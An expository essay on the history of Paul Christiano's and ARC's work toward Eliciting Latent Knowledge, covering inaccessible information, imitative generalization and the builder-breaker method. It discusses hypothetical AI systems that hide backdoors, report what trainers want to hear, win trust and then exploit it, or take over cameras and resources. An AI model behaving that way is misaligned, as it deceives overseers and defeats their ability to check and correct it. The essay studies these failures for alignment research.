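Christiano called one form of the difficulty *informed oversight*. An overseer who scores an AI's actions may not know everything relevant that the AI knows. Suppose an AI proposes a computer design that contains a backdoor. An overseer who doesn't know about the backdoor may give the design a high score, and training will then reward the AI for hiding it. If the overseer always knew at least as much as the AI, somebody better informed would usually approve of the plans that the AI expected to score well.

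Amplification was supposed to produce such an overseer, since the person has many copies of the AI to help. But there seemed to be knowledge that no team could assemble. In a comment under Christiano's *My research methodology* (2021), the alignment researcher Rohin Shah recalls an early example in which a team has to translate between two languages, but each member knows only one of them. However the team divides a sentence, no member knows what the words mean in the other language. A neural network can learn this from a huge collection of texts.

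Christiano recalled discussing the example in about 2016, when he thought the team might do the learning itself by splitting the texts in half, asking one helper what each half showed, and combining the answers. He later said that the summary of what half the texts show would be too large for the trained model to memorize and would take too much computation to recompute for every question.

In *Towards formalizing universality* (2019), Christiano tried to define exactly what the team would need to know. The post compares a question-answering system $A$, such as a team or a debate, with an arbitrary computation $C$. One can ask $A$ what it believes, but has to infer $C$'s beliefs from its behavior, for instance by assuming that a chess program is trying to win and working out what it must believe about the position. $A$ is *ascription universal* if, for any $C$, its beliefs are better than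 those that any reasonable method would ascribe to $C$. $A$ may grow with $C$, but ideally it should need only slightly more computing power than $C$.

"Better" here means that an observer would trust $A$ over $C$. Let $\mathbb{E}$ be the observer's expectations, $\mathbb{E}^1$ those of $A$ and $\mathbb{E}^2$ those of $C$. Then $\mathbb{E}^1$ *dominates* $\mathbb{E}^2$ if, for every bounded quantity $X$ and every suitably simple fact $\Phi$ about the two sets of beliefs,

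$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \Phi(\mathbb{E}^1, \mathbb{E}^2)] = \mathbb{E}[\mathbb{E}^1[X] \mid \Phi(\mathbb{E}^1, \mathbb{E}^2)].$$

For example, if the observer learns that $A$ gives a 5% chance that the computer has a backdoor and $C$ gives 95%, the observer should still put the chance at about 5%. This condition is hard to meet, because the observer should prefer $C$'s answer if $C$ might have noticed something that $A$ missed. A commenter objected that nobody can deduce a system's beliefs from its behavior without assuming something about how rational it is. Christiano replied that he did not need one correct set of beliefs. He said $A$ had to do better than all the reasonable candidates, and only beliefs that $C$ had done real work to get right would be hard to beat.

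The post's list of hard cases is more interesting for ELK. In most of them, $C$ searches for a rule that fits past data and then applies it to new cases. If the rule is a set of axioms, one of which might be that Bob's eyes tend to twitch when he lies, the team can check that the axioms explain the data and follow the same deductions. This is harder if the rule is a simulation that predicts what will happen in a room with Alice and Bob in it by tracking every atom. The simulation in some sense contains beliefs about Alice, but to get at them the team needs a *bridging hypothesis*, which relates facts about atoms to facts about people. Christiano hoped that the team would come to accept the right one because it explained other things they already knew about Alice and Bob.

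The strangest case is a program that forecasts the stock market by filling in a matrix $A$ (a table of numbers, unrelated to the system $A$ above). Each row and column stands for a proposition, and row 0 stands for "the market will go up today". The entry $A_{ij}$ behaves like the probability that propositions $i$ and $j$ are both true, so the entries must satisfy certain constraints. For instance, if proposition $i$ is certain, $A_{ij}$ must equal $A_{jj}$. The program finds the matrix with the largest determinant that satisfies all the constraints, and outputs $A_{00}$. The team can easily learn from experience that the forecasts are good. To learn what probabilities the program assigns to other propositions, the team has to work out which proposition each row stands for and whether the other entries can be trusted as much as the forecasts.

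There may be a mathematical argument for why the method works, but finding it could be much harder than finding the program, and Christiano doubted that every good method of reasoning has such an argument. But he was fairly hopeful that an ideal reasoner could learn to read the matrix, since the right reading would explain both the constraints and the accurate forecasts. He called this "pretty speculative". He was much more worried about opaque computations of this kind than about an AI that reasons its way to a better AI. This worry is recognizably about ontology identification, though he reached it through amplification.

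### Checking and transfer

In June 2020 Christiano described the difficulty more simply and named it *inaccessible information*. He later told the commenter Wei Dai that this description concerned the same kinds of hard cases as the 2019 post and was meant mainly to clarify them.

Suppose somebody has trained and tested an excellent model of what Alice will say next by comparing its predictions with what she actually says. The model may have a detailed representation of her thoughts, since this helps it predict her words. But nobody can check a statement about what she is thinking in the same way, so there is no obvious signal for training the model to report her thoughts.

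Christiano describes two ways for information to become accessible:

- *Checking.* Information is accessible if people can check it themselves, given other accessible information. They can check a claim about what Alice will do. With randomized experiments they can also check, at least statistically, what she would do under various conditions, but only conditions that they are able to create. A single possible test during training is enough.
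- *Transfer.* The simplest model that provides some accessible information may also provide other information, which then counts as accessible too. A model that learns to predict the next day by simulating physics accurately may also predict the next month.

Information is accessible if it belongs to the smallest set closed under both checking and transfer. To build this set, one starts with whatever people can check directly, adds whatever they can check with its help and whatever comes with it by transfer, and repeats until nothing new appears. Everything else is inaccessible. If the set were not required to be the smallest, two uncheckable claims could each count as accessible because the other did.

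Christiano's candidates for inaccessible information include how much money a person really has (rather than what the bank statement shows), whether a computer has been compromised, what is happening 5,000 miles away and whether a convincing argument is correct. He was unsure about long-term predictions, which people cannot check in time and which depend on a form of transfer he called "kind of dicey". He thought transfer was unlikely for Alice's thoughts. A model that predicts her words may have done almost all the work of understanding her, but it would need further machinery to put that understanding into words, and nothing in its training requires it.

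In the Alignment Newsletter, Shah summarized the resulting problem by saying that people only know how to train models on accessible information but want models that use inaccessible information.

### M, M\* and BAD

Trainers could still try to teach the model to talk about Alice's thoughts. They could reward correct answers where they can check them, and at least plausible and consistent answers elsewhere. Christiano compares three policies this training might produce.

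$M$ reports only accessible facts. It can predict what Alice will do next but cannot describe her thoughts. $M^*$, the policy the trainers want, uses all of $M$'s machinery and also translates its picture of Alice's mind into words. It must be somewhat more complex than $M$, since otherwise the information would have been accessible by transfer. The trainers can still tell $M^*$ from $M$ fairly easily, because $M$ will not spontaneously produce a credible story about what Alice is thinking.

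The third policy, which Christiano calls BAD, replaces every question with another one. Asked whether Alice is happy, it works out which answer will most please the person training it, and gives that. More exactly, if $L(x, y)$ is the loss for answering input $x$ with output $y$, then BAD gives whichever $y$ makes $L(x, y)$ smallest. It can do this because the loss is itself accessible. The trainers compute it every time they score an answer, so a good model of the accessible world can predict it. If BAD predicts the loss correctly, then

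$$L(x, \mathrm{BAD}(x)) = \min_y L(x, y) \le L(x, M^*(x)).$$

So $M^*$ can never do better than BAD. As with the two reporters for the vault, the policies tie if the scoring is perfect, and systematic scoring mistakes favor BAD. A weak model might not understand its trainers well enough to predict the loss, in which case $M^*$ might have the lower loss. Christiano expected this advantage to disappear by the time models reached human level. More elaborate checks, such as looking for contradictions among many answers, complicate BAD's calculation, but he thought the basic argument would still hold.

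BAD may also be simpler than $M^*$. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $M$ takes a million bits to describe, that BAD needs 1,000 more to substitute one question for another, and that $M^*$ needs 50,000 more to translate Alice's psychology. If training favors simple models, it will choose BAD when the losses are equal. Speed might favor $M^*$, since BAD has to work out what is true and then decide what to say, while an honest model can report what it has found. A reader doubted that this would help much, because there are many true things to say about Alice, and an honest model also has to consider which of them its listener wants to hear.

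BAD is an early version of the human simulator, and $M^*$ is an early version of the direct translator, but the 2021 report changed a good deal about both. BAD is defined by the loss, whereas the human simulator is defined by a person's beliefs. The two agree as long as the labels come from people watching the footage. If the labels come from somebody who knows more, BAD adjusts automatically, but the human simulator makes mistakes unless it simulates a better-informed person. In the 2020 setup, trainers also rewarded plausible answers to questions they could not check, which more or less encourages the model to tell them what they want to hear. The 2021 baseline has no such reward, but training could still produce the unwanted policy.

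The report's Bayes nets also made it possible to specify what each reporter computes, where the earlier argument has only the word "machinery". The report's questions are also plainer, such as whether a diamond is in a room. A reader of the 2020 argument had suggested that there may be no unique fact about what Alice is really thinking, in which case a model that fails to report it isn't hiding anything. That objection to the Alice example seems fair, but it has much less force against the diamond question.

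### Why inaccessible information might be dangerous

Christiano argues from three premises that a model that cannot explain itself is a safety problem, not just less useful.

People care about inaccessible facts. They want to be well off, not just look well off on camera, and they care about what goes on inside minds, about distant places, and about a future whose value they may need a long time to work out. Someone who cared only about living as long as possible could ask an AI for the plan that maximized their life expectancy, if life expectancy were accessible. But Christiano doubted that anyone could find one accessible quantity that covers everything people care about.

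*Inaccessible information is a competitive advantage.* He imagines a company run entirely on tests of easily measured things. It would use up everything it didn't measure, so its code would become impossible to maintain, it would lose its customers' goodwill, and it would get into trouble with regulators. People who could ask their AI systems only about accessible facts would be at a similar disadvantage against AI systems that took everything into account.

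Some AI systems can use inaccessible information to pursue long-term goals. This requires an accessible goal that accumulating influence would help achieve. For example, a model trained to predict total reward over the next 50 minutes might transfer to predicting it over the next 50 years, and an AI could then plan for reward over that longer period.

If all three hold, such systems could outcompete people and take control of most resources. Christiano had hoped that for any strategy $A$ an AI could use to gain influence for an arbitrary purpose, another AI could use a counterpart $A^*$ to gain influence on behalf of people. But people have to recognize $A^*$ before they can use it, and the fact that $A^*$ leads to human flourishing may be inaccessible, while the fact that $A$ leads to many paperclips is accessible. The key asymmetry, according to Christiano, is that human flourishing requires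 one particular quantity to be accessible, while danger "just requires anything to be accessible".

Because of this asymmetry, doubts about transfer weaken the case for hope more than the case for danger. A model's idea of reward can still be a goal even if it turns into something unintended over 50 years. The third premise is still the least secure. It assumes that a model with the skills for long-term planning will use them in situations unlike its training. Christiano thought this likely but supported it only with general reasoning. He also left aside whether anyone would build such systems, deliberately or by accident.

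Readers raised two further difficulties. One reader asked why information obtained by transfer should count as accessible at all, since the simplest model that gives the right checkable answers might be BAD. Christiano answered that he meant transfer to correct answers, so a model that gives Neptune's weight as 100 kg has not made the true weight accessible. The reader replied that this saved the definition but helped little in practice, because people still could not tell correct transfer from incorrect transfer. The reply seems right, and ELK avoids the difficulty because its goal is to find a training method rather than to classify facts.

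A later reviewer thought a trade-off between safety and performance might be unavoidable. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips can use everything it knows to make them. A system trained by amplification has to rely on what people would conclude after thinking about a problem, and this extra step reduces performance even if nothing goes wrong. Any method for unlocking inaccessible information might also reduce performance or introduce a new weakness. The reviewer put more hope in using safe systems to set up defenses before anyone deployed dangerous ones. If the trade-off is real, no method can meet ELK's competitiveness requirement, and the argument so far does not rule that out.

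### Flint's planets

Alex Flint's *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* (2020) describes an imaginary world that has invented machine learning but not Newtonian mechanics. People there record the planets' positions for a few hundred days and train a network that accurately predicts their positions far into the future. Presumably the network has in some sense discovered the law of gravity, but nobody can extract the law from its millions of parameters. They could also train the network to describe what is going on, but because they don't know the law, they could reward only descriptions that were short and seemed plausible to them, and a plausible description may have little to do with the truth.

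Flint saw this as a general argument against building AI by black-box search, in which one procedure generates candidates and another scores them from the outside. Engineers design most things from an understanding of how they work. Nobody makes chopsticks by producing random shapes in one part of a factory and grading them in another. Flint thought AI researchers should design AI this way more often, from an understanding of how it works. Christiano had described MIRI's approach as despair plus the hope of finding "some other way to produce powerful AI", and Flint found it strange to treat design as an exotic alternative.

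Christiano agreed that the success of design in other fields was a reason for hope, but replied that in AI, search was working much better. He thought AI systems might eventually do the designing, which could narrow the gap. Until then, he preferred to prepare for a world that relied on search, but would switch to design if search came to look hopeless enough. Another commenter pointed out that design might not remove the problem. Someone could understand every part of an AI they built, but once it had read a book, it would contain concepts that nobody had put there.

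One commenter also questioned whether the network would have learned Newtonian mechanics at all, since ancient astronomers predicted the sky with quite different models. If the network predicts the planets by combining circular motions, even an honest description of how it works would not include the law of gravity its owners hoped for. Planetary motion is therefore a less clean example than the diamond, because a network that predicts the results of a theft in detail almost certainly represents the theft.

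### Imitative generalization

Amplification runs into trouble because some of a model's knowledge never passes through the team of assistants. Christiano's *My research methodology* describes a failure in which an AI watches a great deal of video, and gradient descent tries out many possible models of the physical world before settling on a good one. This search takes far more work than the AI can do when it answers a question, so it can't be divided among the assistants. The resulting model also predicts things off screen, such as what code a computer is running. Developers who refuse to use the model fall behind their competitors, but if they use it, the AI may find a plan in which computers out of view take over the cameras, and the team can't find out.

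This gap in cost motivates ELK's competitiveness condition. Christiano and colleagues illustrate the gap with AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. Training a model that can explain why a protein folds as it does may cost much more than training one that only predicts its shape.

*Imitative generalization*, which Christiano introduced in *Learning the prior* a month after he described inaccessible information, is meant to get around this. Ordinary training searches for any model that predicts the data. Imitative generalization searches for one that people can understand and use, perhaps with the help of assistants. Let $z$ be a description of how the world works. The search looks for the $z$ with the highest score

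$$\log \mathrm{Prior}_H(z) + \sum_i \log P_H(y_i \mid x_i, z),$$

where $\mathrm{Prior}_H(z)$ is how plausible people find $z$ before seeing the data, and $P_H(y_i \mid x_i, z)$ is the probability they would give to the observation $y_i$ in situation $x_i$ if they accepted $z$. In the translation example, $z$ might be a dictionary and grammar of the other language. No helper has to know the language, because the search finds the book and the helpers only have to use it. For the vault, people who accepted the best $z$ would ideally be able to predict the video as well as the predictor does, and also say whether somebody had tampered with the camera.

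Christiano then looked for a case where this would fail. Suppose the best model of the world describes it only in terms of atoms, and predicts human behavior by simulating the atoms in people. Suppose also that the training data is easy to read off the simulation, for example from the atoms in the memory of the computer that stores the video. Any $z$ that lets people predict the video must contain the atomic model and this read-out rule, but it need not include a way to tell which atoms make up a diamond.

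Suppose, with invented numbers, that the atomic model and the read-out rule take 1,000 bits to describe, and that an account of how atoms relate to diamonds and rooms takes another 200. A $z$ that includes this account predicts the video no better than one that omits it. If people judge a description half as plausible for each extra bit, the longer version scores worse by $200 \ln 2$, or about 139. The search therefore returns the shorter version, and its users can predict every pixel but cannot tell whether the diamond is in the room.

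This also undermines the hope in the 2019 post that the bridging hypothesis's complexity would be justified because it explained things people already knew about Alice and Bob. In this case the read-out rule already explains all the data, so the bridging hypothesis would add complexity without explaining anything more.

Christiano noticed that his story was inconsistent, because a computer cannot run an atom-by-atom simulation of a world that includes itself. But he thought the problem would come back in a more plausible form. A real AI would have to think about some things at a higher level, yet its concepts could still be lower-level than any that people use, or alien and simpler. People would again have a model that predicts the data without referring to what they care about. He admitted that the story was exotic but thought something like it could happen. There were "many obvious ways"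 to try to repair imitative generalization, so the story breaks only the simplest version of the method. The 2021 report describes the same failure in terms of Bayes nets. The net that lets people predict best may have no variable for "diamond" or "robber", and people who adopted it could then label only the observations.

### From goal-seeking agents to ontologies

In a short account of how Christiano came to the subject, Christiano and colleagues connect the atom-level model with no diamonds in it to the dangers people usually worry about with advanced AI. He started from what they call a more ominous case, in which gradient descent produces a "competent consequentialist", an agent that is good at choosing actions for their results. Such an agent might answer truthfully while this earned it trust, then exploit that trust. Its overseers could not foresee this from its record of correct answers,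 so they would need to know what was going on inside it.

Imitative generalization offered a way to avoid having such an agent. Instead of training the agent, people would learn what it knows and act on that knowledge themselves. The atom story shows where this fails. The agent may care about something that is simple in its own model, such as its observations. It can then use the model very effectively, because it only has to find actions after which the camera shows a bright stone. People with the same model could not use it to protect the diamond, or to tell whether a plan the agent proposed would lose it.

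Ontology identification thus became the report's main subject, although the original worry had been the goal-seeking agent. In an appendix, the authors describe what they call a rough hope for dealing with such agents, which is to combine imitative generalization with a further round of ELK applied to the agent that training has produced inside the model. They did not think the two difficulties could be cleanly separated, and were skeptical of research that assumes one is solved in order to work on the other.

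## The builder-breaker game and its standard of evidence

Christiano broke imitative generalization by inventing a world in which it would fail. In *My research methodology* he describes his research in general as alternating between thinking of an alignment algorithm that might work and looking for a plausible story about how it could fail. Christiano and colleagues present the same routine as a game between a builder, who proposes a training strategy, and a breaker, who describes a case where it fails. One person can play both roles, and neither requires training a model.

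### The moves

A round has five steps.

1. The builder proposes a training strategy, such as training the reporter only on questions that people can answer with confidence.
2. The breaker describes a test case, which specifies how the predictor works inside and how people arrive at their answers.
3. The builder says what the desired reporter would do in that case.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead.
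5. The builder may argue that the case is implausible. This can mean asking for more details and finding a contradiction in them, or showing that training would produce the desired reporter after all.

If the builder wins the argument, the breaker has to find another test case. If the breaker wins, the builder needs a new strategy, but often gets to revise the desired reporter first, perhaps by borrowing an idea from the bad one.

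A test case doesn't have to be likely. It has to be possible, and the breaker only fills in the details that affect the strategy. Who is president in the imagined world makes no difference, for example. But the breaker does have to show three things about the model's answer:

- *The model understands the question.* It is enough if the model can predict what people would say about almost any hypothetical case, since it can then work out what they mean by their words.
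- *The answer is plainly wrong.* The question usually concerns something concrete, and the situation is a central example of, say, tampering, not a borderline one.
- *The model knows better.* The case is most convincing when the model correctly predicts the visible effects of an event while denying that the event happened.

Most of the play is informal. The builder usually starts with a broad idea that could lead to many strategies, and the breaker tries to defeat all of them at once. If that proves difficult, the builder fills in details to make the breaker's job easier. Either side must be able to make any vague step more precise on demand. Christiano and colleagues compare this to a mathematician who leaves a proof informal because they expect that it could be formalized. If a vague counterexample had no precise version, they would conclude that they had trusted their intuitions too far.

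Mark Xu gives an example of this kind of precision in *How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective*, which came mostly out of conversations with Christiano. Let $d$ mean that the diamond is in the room, and let $h_x$ and $h_y$ mean that somebody has hacked camera $x$ or camera $y$. Each camera shows a diamond if there is one or if somebody has hacked it:

$$x = d \lor h_x, \qquad y = d \lor h_y.$$

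A reporter that answers with $d$ is clearly right. One that answers with $x \land y$, meaning that both cameras show a diamond, is wrong when somebody has hacked both and taken the diamond. Xu asks whether $d \land \neg h_x \land \neg h_y$ would also be acceptable. This reporter never reports a diamond that is missing, but it reports that the diamond is missing whenever somebody has hacked a camera. If a single hack, $h$, controls both cameras, then $x$ and $y$ both equal $d \lor h$, and swapping $d$ with $h$ leaves both formulas unchanged. No rule based only on these formulas can distinguish the diamond from the hack. Xu takes this as a reason to ask what the toy model has left out.

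The game can end with the builder finding a strategy that nobody can break despite trying hard, which would then be ready for tests in practice. It can also end with the breaker finding a case that defeats every strategy anyone can think of and makes people doubt whether ELK is possible at all. In 2021 Christiano put the chance of finding an alignment strategy with no plausible story of failure at 25–50%. If the search failed, he expected it to turn up some simple situations where serious misalignment seems inevitable. When every algorithm looked doomed, he also allowed himself to add an assumption about the world that makes alignment possible, and to discard the failure stories that violate it.

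### Rounds about data

The baseline strategy fails because the human simulator fits every label that people give after watching the video. The builder's natural response is to get labels from somebody who knows more than the viewers.

A trusted person could operate the vault by hand, try to fool the people watching, and then label the scenes. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws that a person could think of. The operator thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42, and exploits flaw 9. A viewer thinks of flaws 12, 17 and 90, sees that nobody has used them, and concludes that the camera is fine. The operator labels the scene as tampering, so a reporter that simulates the viewer is wrong and the direct translator is right.

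The breaker replies that the operator's plan still uses only ideas that a person could have. A different bad reporter could simulate a far more thorough viewer, who checks for all hundred flaws. Perfect inference would take too much computation, so the breaker settles for a reporter that does the best inference it can with human concepts. This reporter supposedly makes mistakes only when the predictor itself has missed the tampering. The direct translator makes the same mistakes in those cases, so the two reporters are tied again. They give different answers once the vault's AI finds an attack that relies on physics no person knows, such as a way to corrupt a camera's memory under conditions that look harmless.

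If people don't know enough physics, AI assistants could help them learn it. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that debate, amplification and similar methods work as well as anyone hopes. They use "doing science" to mean all the normal ways people improve their understanding. A better-informed operator could then carry out and correctly label attacks that the earlier bad reporter would miss.

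The breaker now argues that gradient descent may be more efficient than science, which is the concern behind the competitiveness condition. The new bad reporter does its best inference in the best model of the world that people could have reached within the budget. The labelers have no better model, so the reporter always looks right to them. But it fails when the vault's AI uses something outside their model.

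This counterexample depends on who has the burden of proof. Christiano and colleagues accept that a builder could defeat it by showing that groups of people doing science can learn anything that gradient descent can. But they don't see how the builder could show this against a breaker who answers "no" whenever the builder asks whether people could have learned something in a particular way. The breaker wins because nobody has a counterargument, which is weaker support than evidence that gradient descent can learn things these groups can't.

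The builder next proposes imitative generalization because it lets people adopt the best model that gradient descent can find. The breaker responds with a case where the best model doesn't include diamonds or robbers. The model could also use those words to refer to different things, which would be worse if nobody noticed.

An earlier version of this story confused a reader of Christiano's 2021 essay, who expected people to notice that they couldn't learn what they cared about from the model and to have the AI search for another. The ELK report's version is less open to this objection because it doesn't require anyone to be fooled. Even if people see that they can't use the model to label scenes, they still have no labels.

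Even then, the builder has an option left, because people can study the model once they have it. Christiano and colleagues compare this to receiving, from aliens who simulate our universe, the simulation's code and the program that turns the simulation into video. People might have needed tens of thousands of years to discover the rules themselves. With the code, they might need only a few years to find out which parts correspond to familiar objects, and the right answer might be obvious once they saw it. However, the builder has to describe how people would recognize the right correspondence in any model the breaker proposes, and a naive search for it could return the human simulator, which is the original problem.

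### Rounds about penalties

Even if no labels can distinguish the two reporters, training might still favor one because of how it works internally. The builder therefore adds a penalty to the loss. With error-free labels, both reporters answer the training questions equally well, so training should favor the one with the lower penalty.

The simplest proposal is to penalize complexity. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of how a person understands the world, including how the person's concepts relate to one another. The direct translator only needs a rule for finding each concept in the predictor. But the translator may need longer rules if the predictor's concepts are further from the person's, while the simulator stays the same size.

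Suppose the person has 5,000 concepts (the numbers here are invented). The human simulator needs 1,000,000 bits to describe these concepts and their relations, plus 10,000 bits to do inference and read the video. A translation rule takes 20 bits per concept if the predictor represents rigid bodies, and this triples with each step down to a lower level of physics.

| What the predictor represents | Bits per rule | Direct translator | Human simulator | Lower penalty |
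|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid bodies | 20 | 100,000 | 1,010,000 | Direct translator |
| Molecules | 60 | 300,000 | 1,010,000 | Direct translator |
| Atoms | 180 | 900,000 | 1,010,000 | Direct translator |
| Fields | 540 | 2,700,000 | 1,010,000 | Human simulator |

The builder can reply by training a separate reporter for a single question, such as how many people are in the room. The direct translator then needs only one rule, which takes 540 bits even at the level of fields, while the human simulator still needs its whole model. On these numbers, the predictor would have to work ten levels below rigid bodies before that one rule took more bits than the simulator.

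Christiano and colleagues insist that the breaker wins eventually, because they see no obvious limit to how complicated translation could become. They concede that the physics example isn't particularly realistic and that the physical world has only finite complexity. They rely on the possibility that other mismatches require equally complicated translation, and note that the insides of existing networks already look complicated. This seems a weaker win for the breaker than the original tie between the two reporters, because it depends on how complicated translation is, which they did not measure.

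A penalty on computation time looks more promising for the builder. The human simulator has to reason through the person's whole model to answer even one question, while the direct translator may be able to look the answer up. The breaker can again make the predictor very large. If it has $10^{13}$ nodes and most answers depend on many of them, looking up an answer also takes a lot of computation. But the predictor has already done the inference in its own model, and the direct translator may be able to reuse that work, while the human simulator has to start from scratch. The direct translator's advantage could grow as the predictor gets larger.

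The breaker then points out that the advantage matters only if the training scenes contain hard enough inference problems. Some problems are certainly too hard for the human simulator, such as reading an encrypted message in the video, but they could be too hard for the direct translator as well. Christiano and colleagues cannot rule out that a cleverly chosen set of scenes would make the direct translator faster, and they leave the question open for later research.

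The builder can also use the order in which the predictor computes things. The predictor produces the predicted video last, so a reporter that reads it is suspicious. The new penalty counts all the computation the predictor needs to produce whatever the reporter reads. It also counts the reporter's own computation, because otherwise the reporter could avoid the penalty by reading only the inputs and redoing the predictor's computation itself.

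Suppose a robber takes the diamond in minute 10 and leaves a fake screen in front of the camera, and the screen rips in minute 50. If the predictor works forward through time, the direct translator can answer "no" as soon as the predictor has processed minute 10. The human simulator can't answer until the predictor has processed minute 50, because its answer depends on whether a viewer will notice the theft.

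The breaker responds with a more careful robber, who tampers with the camera in minute 5 so that it will always show the diamond, and takes the diamond only if nobody can find out. At minute 5 it is still uncertain whether there will be a theft, but it is already certain that no viewer will believe there was one. A bad reporter could stop as soon as it had a good argument that *either* the diamond will be safe *or* people will think it is, so it could say "yes" at minute 5. An honest reporter would have to keep working out whether the diamond will be safe. If the bad reporter's shortcut ever saves computation in training, training may produce that reporter.

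Two other penalties forced the breaker to use narrower cases. One penalizes a reporter for working with many different predictors. The direct translator relies on particular nodes and would give gibberish if somebody rearranged them, while the human simulator needs only the nodes for the video. The breaker proposes a human simulator that has memorized the intended predictor and deliberately gives nonsense with any other. Memorizing the predictor adds little complexity to the reporter if the predictor has a short description. The breaker therefore needs a predictor that is enormous, to beat the complexity and time penalties, but simple to describe. A simulation of low-level physics would be both, since the same few laws apply to every atom. The report's Game of Life appendix works this out in detail.

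The other penalty is for inconsistencies across many inputs. For example, two scenes might be nearly identical except that the tampering is obvious in one and invisible in the other. A reporter that mentions tampering only in the obvious scene is probably a human simulator. The breaker replies that a human simulator could give answers that look consistent, and that this might take little computation because it depends mostly on what people can check. Christiano and colleagues call this argument "very far from watertight". The breaker is still ahead at the end of the published rounds, but with less certain arguments than at the start.

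### Proof, experiment and early cryptography

Christiano and colleagues write that the game plays a role in their work like that of proof in theoretical fields or experiment in empirical ones. They know that many machine learning researchers distrust alignment theory because it seems to lack feedback. They share much of this concern, and think robust progress is very hard without something like proof or experiment. They defend their approach by saying that they work only with strategies and counterexamples they believe they can make precise, so they rarely end up in a philosophical dispute about who has won. If they try to make an idea precise and can't, they count that as a failure they can learn from.

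Xu draws a closer parallel with experiment, saying that a theorist also explores data, forms hypotheses and tries to falsify them, but that the data are thought experiments, toy examples and calculations. Xu would start to worry after spending about three days on one part of the process, such as proposing algorithms, without the feedback that comes from moving on to another. Xu concedes that theory is harder than empirical work because good feedback from the real world is scarce.

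Rohin Shah was "super on board" with Christiano's method at a high level, and thought that loops guided by counterexamples were great. A commenter under the same essay explained the idea formally. The researcher wants to establish

$$\exists x\, \forall y\; P(x, y),$$

where $x$ is an alignment proposal, $y$ is a plausible world, and $P(x, y)$ means that the proposal is safe in that world. One starts with some $x$ and an empty list $Y$, and looks for a world $y$ in which $x$ fails. If there is none, the work is done. Otherwise one adds $y$ to the list, finds a new $x$ that is safe in every world on the list, and repeats. Each step has to deal with only one of the two quantifiers, which makes it much easier than the original problem. Computer scientists use the same loop to generate programs automatically.

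The formula helps show when a paper counterexample can stand in for an experiment. If someone claims that a strategy works however the model thinks, a single possible case where it fails refutes the claim, and running the strategy on a real model would add nothing. When computers run this loop, a program usually searches for counterexamples and can sometimes establish that none remain. In ARC's game, the only evidence that none remain is that people have looked and found none. The players also have to judge $P$ for themselves, including whether training would produce the bad reporter. That is fairly easy when the two reporters have exactly the same loss, but much harder when the answer depends on which of them would need more bits or more time. Paper cases also cannot show how often real training produces a human simulator.

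Computer scientists are used to designing algorithms for the worst case, but their worst case is usually something more definite, such as a particular network of points and lines on which an algorithm runs slowly. Christiano accepts that this is a real difference. A theorist may begin with a vague hard case, such as two dense clusters joined by only two lines, but can list every point and line if necessary, whereas nobody can specify every detail of a story about the world. He thinks this makes the theorist's intuitions about hard cases better grounded. In practice he sees mostly a difference of degree, since theorists rarely write out the whole network either.

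He offers the early days of modern cryptography as a precedent. One could have described its method then as telling a story about how someone learns something about your secret. Such stories only gradually turned into exact definitions such as semantic security, which roughly requires that an encrypted message reveal nothing useful about its contents to anyone with realistic computing power. Researchers studying interactive proofs likewise worked with intuitive ideas of "cheating" and "learning" before they could define them.

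Christiano admits that most of theoretical computer science gets through this stage quickly. He attributes this partly to the field's growing dislike of anything hard to formalize, and notes that very few people had tried his approach to alignment. The precedent shows that informal stories can lead to exact definitions. But the cryptographers knew from their definitions what to prove, whereas ARC did not expect to have a formal definition of ELK until somebody had solved it.

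The analogy with cryptography had made Wei Dai more pessimistic about alignment, and he asked why it had not affected Christiano the same way. Dai had cited practical systems that turned out to be insecure despite their security proofs. Christiano replied that people don't expect such proofs to rule out every attack. He strongly expected that theorists had described attacks on those systems before anyone built them, and that the builders hadn't cared enough about security. He suggested testing this on SSH, a widely used protocol for logging in to remote computers. He guessed that people already knew of a material weakness in its security proof, and that if they didn't, an interested layperson could find one with moderate effort. He added that concrete examples of analyses that were wrong in subtle and surprising ways might make him more pessimistic.

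If Christiano is right about this, attacks worked out on paper are quite reliable, and guarantees worked out on paper are much less so. For ELK, that would mean taking the breaker's wins seriously and being cautious about any win for the builder. His own plans are consistent with this. Before using an algorithm where failure would be catastrophic, he would want to prove its key properties where possible, but also to test it on inputs chosen to make it fail, alter training runs to be as unfavorable as possible, and measure how its behavior changes with scale.

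### What counts as a plausible story

Much of the discussion of the method was about the word "plausible". Shah asked how to tell when a failure story is compelling enough to justify going back to look for a new algorithm. The worry about translating between languages had been around since about 2016, yet work on amplification had continued. Christiano answered that he regards a story as "basically plausible until proven implausible". He didn't think amplification had ever reached a point where nobody could tell a story about how it would fail. He also saw no clear line between changing an algorithm a lot and starting a new one.

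Another commenter described a scale of standards for an alignment scheme. The "naive" researcher is satisfied with a story about how the scheme works. The "typical-case" researcher looks hard for failures and wants failure not to be the most likely outcome. The "worst-case" researcher keeps looking until no plausible failure is left. "Ordinary paranoia" requires that no failure be logically and physically possible, and a "security mindset" also requires an explicit argument for safety from concrete and very likely premises. The commenter placed Christiano at the worst-case standard but noted that it becomes ordinary paranoia if the bar for plausibility is low and the typical-case standard if the bar is high.

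Christiano didn't think he needed to draw a firm line between plausible and implausible failures, because the most plausible remaining failure can become less and less plausible over time, until it is obviously impossible. Once failure stories started to seem impossible, he would try to write an argument that no failure could occur, although he expected experiments to be replacing more and more of the theory by then.

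Shah later pressed the point with a story that seems to fit every algorithm. A designer fails to consider some circumstance, and the model learns a rule of thumb that works in all the circumstances the designer did consider but fails when the neglected one occurs. Shah asked why this story, which is always possible, doesn't rule out every algorithm. Christiano replied that he starts with more or less this story but then has to explain why the rule and the circumstance would lead the model to kill people. He adds details until he either finds a contradiction or becomes fairly convinced that he could fill in the rest. He can't specify a billion parameters, so at some point he stops and accepts that the story is plausible enough.

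Shah did not object to this but noted that the method takes a fair amount of intuition and discretion, and did not feel able to use it. Ben Pace recommended the essay to readers of the forum LessWrong, called it the best way to engage with Christiano's work, and thought people should have to read it before the ELK report. Like Shah, though, Pace noted that the method relies on judgment, in this case about what counts as a plausible failure, a sufficiently precise algorithm or a sufficiently doomed one. Pace first wrote that the essay substantially raised the probability of solving the alignment problem, but then deleted the sentence.

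The game seems to fall short of an experiment mainly in this respect, since other people can repeat an experiment without sharing its designer's instincts. The ELK report improves on the 2021 essay by listing what a breaker has to show and publishing the rounds, so readers can check each one. Readers will probably agree about the glass copy, but they may well disagree about whether translation could ever need more bits than a model of a person.

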